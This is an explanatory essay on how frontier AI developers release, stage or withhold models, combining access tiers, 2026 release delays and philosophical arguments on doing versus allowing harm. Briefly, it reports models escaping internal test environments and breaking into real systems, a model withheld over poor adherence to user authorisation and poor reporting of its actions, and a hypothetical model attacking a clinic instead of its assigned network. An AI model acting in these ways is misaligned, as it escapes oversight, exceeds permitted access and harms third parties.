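# Releasing or Withholding Frontier AI Models: How the Decision Is Made and Judged

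## What it means to release or withhold a model

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model whose abilities are at or near the limit of what any existing system can do. The company that trains one (the developer) can keep it for its own staff, lend it to a few outside organisations, sell access to the public, or publish it for anyone to copy. The developer releases the model if it lets outsiders use it in any of the last three ways, and withholds it if it doesn't, whether temporarily or permanently. A frontier model can help some people do serious harm and help others prevent it, so either releasing or withholding it may leave somebody worse off.

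A model at the frontier one year may not be there the next. Regulators wanted a more fixed criterion, so they used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite two such thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the American Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Computation becomes a less reliable measure of a model's abilities as training methods improve, so Toh and Jain would give more weight to direct tests of dangerous abilities.

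Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes them as the settings a model learns during training. Anyone who loads the file onto suitable computers can run the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that the file is therefore both information, which its holder can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which people can be given limited use of without seeing the file. Most of a developer's options depend on letting people use the model without giving them the weights. They also depend on preventing theft, because a thief who copies the weights of a withheld model can run it and share it with others.

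The abilities that cause most worry are dual use, meaning that they can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A model that finds a software flaw in a hospital's records system shows an intruder the way in and shows the hospital's technician what to repair. The intruder then writes an attack, while the technician must write a patch, test it and install it on every machine. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the main developers, argues that the systems people fear are also likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He has an obvious interest in the claim, but the hospital example does not depend on his word. Shevlane adds a second kind of dual use, in which someone with the weights retrains a model built only for harmless purposes to serve harmful ones.

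### The options, from closed to open

The practice of ranking these options comes from two works. Shevlane (2022) proposed "structured access", in which users reach a model through an interface that the developer controls and never receive enough information to rebuild it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, drawn from systems announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes a model easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control.

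The ladder below adapts that ordering to the choices developers faced in 2026. It leaves out staged release, a way of moving between rungs over time, and divides hosted access by the number of safeguards between the user and the model.

| Option | Who can use the model | Who can monitor its use | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer |
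| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | The developer, if it hosts the model | The developer, unless a partner holds a copy |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Any customer who accepts the terms | The developer or the cloud provider | The developer or the cloud provider, for one user or for all |
| Hosted access with fewer safeguards | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | The developer, which knows who they are | The developer, user by user |
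| Open weights | Anyone with the file and the hardware to run it | Nobody beyond each holder | Nobody, once copies are out |

Internal use can be so secret that, as Solaiman notes, only a select group within the company knows the model exists. Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent harm from its internal use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 models from several developers escaped their internal test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

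Developers usually give selected partners access before a wider release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying subscribers over the following days. When the partners are defenders, the interval before public access is a defender-first window. Any such arrangement is vulnerable to leaks, because partners can share a password or a screen, or send on the weights if they hold them. Solaiman still considers selecting partners a useful barrier because it makes sharing harder, even though the developer cannot monitor all of it.

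With hosted access, the model runs on machines that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and the public sends requests to it. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, and they can be technical or procedural. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who intend to use it that way. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around use controls by altering the model or building their own version. The developer can also tighten its rules later or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The decision to stop does not always begin with the developer. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) includes a "White House shutdown" in a timeline of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

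*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the main drawbacks of this control: the provider may see what its users ask and receive, and it may exclude people through cost or eligibility rules. Solaiman worries about power concentrating in the few companies that can afford to build such systems, and about outside researchers being able to query a model but not examine it. Shevlane responds to the charge of centralisation by arguing that the company need not be the one to decide, since other bodies could take over decisions about access or governments could regulate them. This answers the charge in principle but does not help a researcher whom a company turns away today.

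Hosted access with fewer safeguards exists because the ordinary safeguards also restrict defenders. OpenAI said that the stricter cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). It plans to support approved defensive work through a programme named Daybreak, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. This option is hard to place on a scale of openness because vetted users get more of the model's capabilities than the public does, but there are fewer of them. Whether it is "more open" depends on whether one counts people or capabilities. Toh and Jain similarly argue that the whole debate conflates how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability.

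Open weights, unlike every option above them in the table, let users run the model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and check it without asking permission. Users can also remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Toh and Jain oppose publishing frontier weights, but they concede the benefits of open weights and would still allow them for less capable models. Even with open weights, access is uneven, because few people own the hardware needed to run a very large model. Commey therefore dates effective access from when a given user has both the file and the means to run it. Solaiman reserves the term "fully open" for releases that also include the training data and the other components.

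### Between releasing and withholding

Few release decisions are a plain yes or no, and the most common middle course is delay. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to what users had authorised and how it reported what it had done. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as a replacement for the scrapped update, so for customers the decision meant a wait of some weeks.

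Delaying a model's training differs from withholding the model, because there is no model yet to withhold. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced both a training delay and a pause in releases, and some headlines merged them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, which is withholding, and had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Outsiders can verify very little of either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The critic accepts that something was delayed, because the company had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

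A developer can also release a model with part of its ability missing. Shevlane's example is a Google image-recognition service whose facial recognition works only on a particular set of celebrities. This approach is practical when the developer hosts the model but works badly when the developer hands over the files, as Microsoft researchers found with a chatbot named DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model could not generate text without that code, but users who found a substitute online regained its full ability. Shevlane concludes that no partial amount of "how to" information permits the good uses while blocking the bad ones.

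### One harm from each choice

Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An extortionist uses it to find a flaw in a clinic's systems and break in. The clinic cancels an operation, and a patient, Anna, suffers lasting injury. Now suppose the developer withholds the model instead. Criminals find the same flaw without it and break into the same clinic. With the model, the clinic's technician would have found and fixed the flaw in time. Another patient, Ben, suffers the same injury.

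In both stories a criminal does the damage, and the developer could have prevented it by choosing differently. Many people will feel that the developer is more to blame in Anna's case, where it supplied the means, than in Ben's, where it failed to supply a remedy. Others will say that the injuries count equally, and that the developer should choose whichever policy leads to fewer of them. This is the question of acts and omissions applied to AI models, and the answer depends largely on whether the feeling about Anna reflects a real moral difference.

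The stories leave out what would have happened otherwise. To say that a choice caused harm is to compare the result with a baseline, and the amount of harm depends on which baseline is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals would break into 100 clinics a year if no such model existed, 140 if they had only last year's model, and 150 if the developer released the new one. The total with the new release is 50 higher than in a world without such models, and 10 higher than with only last year's model. If a rival already sells something nearly as good, so that there would be 148 break-ins anyway, the release adds 2. That last figure is the marginal risk, the harm beyond what people could already do with substitutes.

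Each comparison has a legitimate use. Comparing against a world without models shows the effect of the technology as a whole, and comparing against last year's model shows what the latest step adds. A developer that wants to know what difference its own choice makes will compare its model with its rivals' models. But if every developer uses that baseline, each can report that its release added almost nothing, even though together they account for all 50.

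The baseline also changes how withholding looks. If the baseline is a world without the model, a developer that withholds it fails to help Ben but takes nothing from him. If the clinic had good reason to expect the release and had planned its defences around it, withholding the model looks more like taking something away. Ben also loses less if the technician could have bought a rival's model that did the job.

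People also have different alternatives when a model is withheld. Commey starts from the premise that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get an equivalent ability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, or buy access through a middleman. A technician defending a small clinic's systems probably can't do any of this. Withholding may therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it was aimed at. Commey does not take this as proof that release is better, because easy public access also brings in casual attackers who had no substitute before.

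### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

- **2019:** OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months (Solaiman).
- **2020:** OpenAI offers GPT-3 to approved users through a hosted interface (Shevlane).
- **2022:** Stability AI hosts its image model Stable Diffusion, and the weights leak 12 days later (Solaiman).
- **2022:** BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, releases its language model BLOOM fully open (Solaiman).
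- **2024:** A US government agency, the NTIA, finds that the evidence does not yet justify restricting open weights (Toh and Jain).
- **February to June 2026:** Anthropic keeps Mythos from the general public, by Amodei's later account (Tech Trenches).
- **September 2026:** OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations (OpenAI).
- **28 September 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont).
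- **9 November 2026:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Tech Trenches).
- **17 November 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter cyber safeguards (EconoTimes).
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei discloses a pause in general releases until Anthropic's misuse filters improve (Johnson).

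## Is releasing an act and withholding an omission?

In common-sense morality, a person's reasons against doing harm are stronger than their reasons against allowing an equivalent harm. Philosophers call this the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019, *The Paralysis Argument*). If a developer would do harm to Anna by releasing a model, and would only allow an equal harm to Ben by withholding it, the doctrine favours withholding.

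A release also actively helps people, so the doctrine needs a second principle. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide can reach them in time only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think he must stop. Shelly Kagan pointed out that driving on would also actively save the five, so forbidding it requires the further principle that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for conferring an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the Harm Benefit Asymmetry. Anyone who opposes a release because of the harm to Anna, while accepting that it would save several Bens, relies on both the doctrine and this asymmetry.

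Publishing a model is a physical action and leaving it on a server is not, but that difference doesn't settle which choice does harm and which merely allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two examples. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by doing nothing, while a benefactor who phones her attorney to cancel a donation lets a starving child die by doing something. Withholding a model also involves actions, such as guarding the weights and turning customers away. A developer can do harm without intending it, or when the harm was only probable, just as a driver who runs someone over by accident has still killed her. Intention and probability matter morally, but they are separate from whether the developer did the harm or allowed it.

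### Where philosophers draw the line

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, argues that nobody can judge whether the distinction between doing and allowing matters without first knowing what it is. The main proposals for defining it differ in ways that change how a release is judged.

Foot considered how an agent was related to the sequence of events that led to a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she described four relations: an agent can start the sequence, keep it going when it would have stopped, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or fail to stop it. She counted the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing it, and she called removing a barrier "enabling". She explained the moral difference by arguing that a right against interference is generally stronger than a right to be helped.

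Warren Quinn (1989) argued that an agent does harm, rather than allowing it, when the contribution that most directly explains the harm is an action, either the agent's own or that of an object serving the agent. In his example, a passenger on a train wants to reach some drowning people and sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but lets it run so that he can reach them. Quinn thinks he kills the person on the track. A passenger who left the train running for some unrelated reason, and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had stopped it, would only have let the person die.

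Quinn defended the distinction on the grounds that people own their bodies. If others could injure a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't show why protection against being harmed should take precedence, since a rule that favoured rights over the upper half of the body would also give him some say.

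Jonathan Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways an agent could have behaved. If most of them would have avoided the harm, she does it, and if most would have led to it, she allows it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost anything else he might have done would have spared it, but someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car only lets it die, because almost anything else he might have done would also have left it there. Bennett concluded that this difference has no moral importance in itself, and suggested that killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid.

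Bennett's count gives some strange results. In Quinn's example, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett has to say that Henry does the harm by lying still. Howard-Snyder's counterexample bears more directly on AI. An assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to fire if the first hesitates. Most of what the first assassin could have done would still have ended in the victim's death, so by Bennett's count he merely allows the death, though he plainly kills the victim. Likewise, a developer can't turn doing harm into allowing it by pointing to a rival who was about to release the same thing, even if the rival's plans affect how much harm the developer's own choice adds.

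Jeff McMahan (1993) examined cases in which someone removes protection from others. In one, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village. He phones to stop the payment. In another, a firefighter sets up a net under someone leaping from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away. The man who phones allows the villagers to die, while the enemy kills the person who leapt. Under McMahan's test, withdrawing protection counts as allowing only if the person withdrawing it had provided it, and only if it either needed further contribution from him or was not yet working.

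Fiona Woollard (2015) uses "substantial" facts to explain what makes someone's behaviour part of one of Foot's sequences. These are roughly facts about what is the case rather than about what is absent. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of them runs from the agent's behaviour to a harmful effect on something that belongs to another person. An absence is normally only a background condition, but the absence of a barrier that belonged to the victim can be a link in the chain. Woollard thereby fills the gap that Howard-Snyder found in Quinn. For people's bodies and belongings to be truly theirs, others must not intrude on them or be free to requisition them whenever they need help. A review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that her account of how one link depends on another seems to leave out some clear cases of doing harm.

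### Whether the line matters

James Rachels (1975) used a pair of cases to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In one, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones plans to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith behaves no worse than Jones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia collects several replies. Scott Hill objects that the cases aren't properly matched, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could not. He adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones. Frances Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill the culprit if that would bring the child back, and answers yes for Smith and no for Jones.

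Quinn's reply is more useful for judging a company. He understood the doctrine as a claim about how much justification an act needs, which leaves open how much blame an unjustified act deserves. Police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by police is, if anything, worse. By the same reasoning, a developer that withholds a defensive tool out of spite may deserve as much blame as one that carelessly releases a dangerous model, even if releasing generally needs more justification.

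Kagan argues against both Rachels's inference and the distinction itself. He points out that a factor can matter in one pair of cases and not in another, because moral considerations need not simply add up. He also doubts that any version of the distinction can both fit ordinary judgments and carry moral weight. Suppose that allowing a harm means that it would have happened even if the agent had never existed. A king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten, so this test wrongly implies that the king killed him. Suppose instead that the test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had responded differently. Then the distinction disappears, because someone who lets a swimmer drown could have responded by rescuing them.

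Kagan's argument is harder to answer than Rachels's, and it applies to release decisions too. The claim that a harm "would have happened anyway" means little until someone specifies whether to imagine away the developer, the model or this month's launch. Still, even people who would do harm to achieve a better total seem to treat doing and allowing harm differently. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a bystander who can turn a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Many philosophers think he may, though Thomson later changed her mind. Kamm changed the case to put five people on each track. If doing and allowing harm were morally equivalent, the bystander could toss a coin, but he clearly must not turn the trolley. So if releasing a model is a way of doing harm, a tie between lives lost and lives saved counts against the release.

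### Harm that somebody else chooses

Philosophers disagree about how to classify Foot's barrier cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Quinn and Bennett treat everyone who removes a barrier as doing harm, those who follow Foot treat them all as allowing it, and McMahan and Woollard decide case by case. Some philosophers add a third category. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland say that people who remove barriers enable harm, meaning that something they did is relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects their action to it. On this view, people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Experiments by Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Øverland (2014) suggest that ordinary people also distinguish removing a barrier from both doing and allowing harm.

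Releasing a model doesn't quite fit the philosophers' idea of enabling, because their enablers take something away, whereas a developer supplies something. A physical process also runs from the model, through the extortionist's computer, to the clinic's records. Only his free decision to attack might interrupt that process. Quinn was willing to give such decisions weight. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, he suggested exempting harms that are remote from what the agent does and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing.

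MacAskill and Mogensen reject the exemption. They imagine an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that he will use them to murder civilians and that he will buy from a competitor if she refuses. She should refuse, and they think the doctrine explains why, so it must apply to harms that someone causes through another person's choice. They also quote Foot's remark that having someone killed, though not strictly killing him, "seems just the same morally speaking".

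The dictator's guilt doesn't cancel the arms trader's. But she knows who her customer is and what he wants the weapons for, and a person who has someone killed wants the victim dead. A developer that opens a model to the public knows only that some users will do harm with it while many others use it honestly, so these cases show less about the developer. Supplying a means of harm with only that knowledge seems more serious than standing by and less serious than doing the harm oneself. It becomes more serious as the developer learns more about a particular user. Most harm from release is harm that the model enables users to do, because the model that worries people most, one that finds software flaws, usually injures nobody until a user aims it at a target. That share may shrink as models do more on their own.

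### Five release decisions

Most of these accounts were developed from cases about trolleys, trains and respirators. The table applies their tests to AI models and does not report the philosophers' own conclusions. McMahan's test applies only when someone withdraws a protection, so his name appears in only one row.

| Case | Doing harm | Allowing harm | Something between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses a released model | Bennett; Woollard, unless a free choice breaks the chain | Foot, if the model only removed an obstacle | Barry and Øverland, if a free choice breaks the process; Quinn, with his exemption |
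| A released model itself does the damage | Foot, Quinn, Bennett, Woollard, Barry and Øverland | Nobody | Nobody |
| A developer never offers a defensive tool | Nobody | Foot, Quinn, Bennett, Woollard, Barry and Øverland | Nobody |
| A developer cuts off users who rely on a tool | Quinn, Bennett | Foot; McMahan, if the developer must keep the tool running; Woollard, if the tool is still the developer's own | Barry and Øverland |
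| A developer withholds the remedy for a danger it created | Nobody, if one looks only at the present decision | Foot, Quinn, Bennett, Woollard, Barry and Øverland, on the same condition | Anyone who also counts the earlier act |

**A user misuses a released model.** This is Anna's case, and Foot's verdict depends on what the extortionist was doing beforehand. If he had been attacking the clinic for months and needed only to find the flaw, the model removed an obstacle to a sequence already in motion. If he got the idea from seeing what the model could do, there was no sequence already in motion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Samuel Rickless similarly argues that pulling a gallows lever starts the harm, because nothing threatened the condemned man until then. The extortionist's own decision still separates the developer from the injury. But attackers whom the model drew in count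 more heavily against a release than attackers it only helped.

McMahan's test is too lenient on developers that weaken their safeguards. A developer that loosens a misuse filter withdraws a protection that it provided and had to keep running, so under his test it merely allows the misuse that follows. But the filter protected people from a danger that the developer itself created by selling the model.

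Suppose a released model does the damage itself. A company asks it to test the company's own network, and it breaks into a clinic's instead. There is no criminal to share the blame. The closest precedent is Quinn's train, because Quinn accepts that an object can act for a person. A developer that learns what its hosted model is doing, and leaves it running because it wants the revenue, resembles the passenger who doesn't stop the train because he wants to arrive.

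Handing the decision to a machine doesn't seem to help either. MacAskill and Mogensen adapt a case of Kamm's in which a community considers buying an ambulance controlled by AI. The ambulance will not brake for a pedestrian if running him over would save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so everyone's chances improve. They still think it would be wrong for the community to use it. It is difficult to decide how to divide the harm between the company that built the model and the customer who set it to work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Woollard thinks the answer for designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

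**A developer never offers a defensive tool.** On every account that applies, the developer allowed Ben's injury. Cancelling a planned launch requires actions such as meetings and announcements, but the phone call to the accountant was also an action, and the danger to the clinic still comes from criminals. Kamm adds that the victim of a letting-die loses only what he would have had through the other person's help. This makes withholding easier to justify but doesn't always excuse it. Parents who let a child starve have only allowed a death, and nobody thinks that lessens the wrong. A developer doesn't have a parent's responsibility for every clinic in the world, but if it could protect thousands of them with little sacrifice and without helping attackers, it would need a good reason to refuse, regardless of the law on rescue.

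**A developer cuts off users who rely on a tool.** By McMahan's test, a developer that stops hosting its own defensive tool allows the harm that follows, because the tool needed the developer's continued effort. A government that orders the same shutdown does harm, because it withdraws protection that somebody else provided. For Woollard, the answer depends on whom the protection belongs to. If the clinic has paid for a year of service, it has some claim to the protection, and a developer that removes it before the year ends starts to resemble the enemy who removes the net.

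The clinic has a stronger claim if it relied on the developer, for example by cancelling another security service because the developer had promised to protect it. When the developer leaves, the clinic loses protection it would have kept without that promise, so Kamm's reason for treating letting die more leniently no longer applies. A developer that enrols hospitals in a defensive programme has taken on a protective role. It owes them at least enough notice to find a replacement, though it doesn't have to serve them indefinitely.

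**A developer withholds the remedy for a danger it created.** Suppose last year's model taught criminals to find a certain kind of flaw, and this year's unreleased model can repair it. The philosophical parallel is a poisoner who put a lethal dose in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Jason Hanna's argument that staying silent falls between doing and allowing harm. If the poisoner must choose between warning the drinker and saving five strangers from drowning, she has to warn the drinker, though someone with no part in the poisoning would save the five. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious person on a mountain path to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink.

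Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can defend this extra concern. He finds "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everybody's. The objection has some force against a person who wants to avoid personal guilt, but less against a firm that profited from creating the danger and is better placed than others to undo it. Charlotte Unruh answers a different complaint, that such cases are contrived, with the example of people who must decide whether to limit the effects of their past carbon emissions.

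The poisoner's limits apply to the developer too. If the new model would also help attackers injure new people, the duty to protect last year's victims doesn't by itself justify releasing it. The developer still owes those victims a remedy, but it can provide one without releasing the model, by using the model itself to find the flaws and then sending out patches. A developer that could do this and doesn't is failing in a duty, even though its present decision, considered alone, is an omission.

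### Andreessen's charge of murder

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the most extreme case against restraint. Its author, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology, writes that people will die if AI is slowed at all. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them and somebody stopped that AI from existing.

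Murder is a kind of wrongful killing, and a developer that never offers a tool doesn't kill under any of the accounts that apply to it. Rachels would reject that defence, but even his argument doesn't fully support Andreessen's charge of murder. Jones is as bad as Smith because Jones wants his cousin dead. A developer that withholds a model for fear of what criminals would do with it doesn't want anyone dead. If failing to prevent a death were murder regardless of motive, people who could give more to famine relief and don't would be murderers too.

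The charge fits an outsider better than a developer. Andreessen writes about AI that was "prevented from existing", which suggests a person who stops others from building it, like the enemy who removes another man's net. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Matthew Hanser calls this preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is worse than merely allowing harm when the person blocking the resources that victims need doesn't own those resources. A legislature that banned a working diagnostic tool for no good reason would deserve something like this criticism. The comparison weakens when the tool doesn't exist yet, because there is no net to remove, only an expectation that somebody would have made one.

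The charge also leaves out the lives that AI could end, which a critic in Fortune (2023) notes are just as theoretical as the lives it could save. If Andreessen counts a death from delay as murder because somebody could have prevented it, he has to count a death from a reckless release the same way. The argument then depends on which deaths are more numerous, and he assumes an answer without defending it. He still makes a reasonable point that patients who die during a delay belong in the calculation, even though nobody can name them.

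### Whether restraint needs the justification

James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University in New York, defends innovation more carefully. In *A Case Study in Acceleration AI Ethics* (2025), he argues that the right answer to risks raised by innovation is more innovation. He adds that innovation has value in itself, that the unknown should encourage people, that governance should be decentralised and that ethics should be embedded. He had developed this position earlier, in *Acceleration AI Ethics, the Debate between Innovation and Safety*, by contrasting Stability AI's strategy for its image model with OpenAI's strategy for its own.

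The claim that innovation has intrinsic value shifts the burden of proof. A developer has to show that a new system's effects on society are good before going ahead if those effects are all that make it worthwhile. But if innovation is worth having for its own sake, the developer already has a reason to go ahead and has to justify holding back instead. In an interview, *When Freedom and Authenticity Diverge*, Brusseau describes precaution as an attempt to extinguish the unexpected. He thinks the dispute will depend on what innovation and the unknown are worth, and that people will disagree about this.

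The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing puts the burden of justification on whoever might do the harm, and it has the stronger argument on this point. Anna didn't choose the adventure, and a developer's love of the unknown doesn't justify the risk to a patient who shares none of the excitement. A person can also have a reason to do something without owing others an explanation for not doing it. In 3:16 AM's *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard gives the example of a marathon for a life-saving charity, which she clearly has a moral reason to run, though nobody is entitled to demand that she justify staying at home.

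Intrinsic value is also a stronger argument for building a model than for releasing it, because a withheld model is an innovation that has already happened. Release adds what other people do with the model. Brusseau's claim that innovation solves its own problems is more relevant to release, since outsiders often find the repairs. But the repair has to arrive before the attack, and a clinic's technician usually needs longer than the intruder. His worked example is a conversational tool made by Telus, a Canadian telephone company, and he admits that real-world ambiguities blur the theory. Success with that tool would be weak evidence about a model that can break into hospitals. His rule seems right for harmless systems: where nobody can name a serious danger, whoever wants to withhold a useful model should have to say why.

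### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a constraint against doing anything that could hurt anyone would, if taken seriously, forbid almost everything. A cautious developer might apply such a constraint to its releases if it believes that doing harm is much worse than allowing it.

They begin with a drive to the supermarket that slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which person comes to exist. That person will affect others, who will affect others again. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so over the generations the drive will lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened. It will also prevent deaths, probably about as many.

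The unforeseeable harms and benefits may roughly cancel out for someone who only adds up outcomes, but not for someone who accepts the doctrine. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and the player gets a dollar either way. Believers in the doctrine should refuse to roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. But every trip to the shop also carries a chance of saving someone and a chance of killing someone, so they should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this absurd conclusion counts against the principles that led to it.

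Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, record the view that actively doing good, unlike doing harm, has no special moral significance and so deserves no extra weight. MacAskill and Mogensen support this with a case in which someone has a single vial of medicine. She can use it to save one person, or let another rescuer use it to save five. She should obviously hand it over, so saving people oneself can't matter much more than letting others save them.

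Another reply is to ignore consequences that nobody could foresee. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2021) answer that "unforeseeable" would have to mean something like "too improbable to count", and that no single cut-off works. A chance small enough to disregard when one life is at stake may be far too large when a million are. They recommend avoiding paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to do good with a focus on the long term, though this would require much more of people than common-sense morality does.

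*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) offers a reply with fewer drawbacks, which depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm as judged beforehand. A drive to the supermarket does not predictably worsen anyone's prospects, so the special constraint on doing harm need not forbid it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's one-sentence summary reverses the condition, apparently by mistake, since the reversed version would leave the paralysis in place.) MacAskill and Mogensen would object that their ambulance improves everyone's chances and still seems wrong to use. But the ambulance will run people over by design, in circumstances the community knows about, and a shopping trip involves nothing similar.

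A developer therefore can't justify withholding a model merely because its use by millions will somehow, somewhere, lead to a death, since the same is true of its staff's journeys to work. But the argument doesn't defeat the objection that releasing a model predictably increases risk. A model that finds software flaws makes every clinic easier to attack, but it helps protect only those with someone who can use it. The overall risk may fall for a well-staffed hospital, while a small clinic with no technician gets the added danger without the protection. The objection to doing or enabling harm is strongest on behalf of that clinic's patients.

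## Evidence that harm by action is judged more harshly

Much of the case for the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing rests on how people react to examples such as the driver on the narrow path. Psychologists have measured such reactions, and many call the pattern omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by inaction. The word "bias" implies that the reaction is a mistake, which defenders of the doctrine deny. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, argue that defending the distinction by appealing to intuition begs the question, because people disagree about whether the intuition is correct. Experiments can't settle that dispute, but they can help establish how common the reaction is and what makes it stronger.

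### Vaccines that kill fewer children than the disease

Ritov and Baron asked students about an imaginary flu that kills 10 children in every 10,000. A vaccine prevents the flu completely, but its side effects kill some children. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. In the first experiment, 53 undergraduates gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine that a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Of these students, 23% would tolerate no deaths, 57% set a limit between 1 and 8 per 10,000, and only 9% answered 9 or 10.

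The answers changed when Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Now 47% accepted the maximum risk. Several students explained that in the original version the vaccine killed children who would otherwise have lived. If releasing a model endangers a small clinic while protecting a well-staffed hospital, it likewise puts people at risk who would otherwise have been safe.

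Some students objected to compulsion, which could account for part of the first result. In the second experiment, 28 students therefore said both whether they would support a vaccination law and whether they would vaccinate their own child. Among the 24 who understood the task, the highest acceptable death rate from the vaccine averaged 5.8 per 10,000 for the law and 5.5 for their own child, which was not a significant difference. For their own child, they accepted 7.1 deaths per 10,000 when the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the flu. In that case, the parents would have failed to save the child rather than caused its death.

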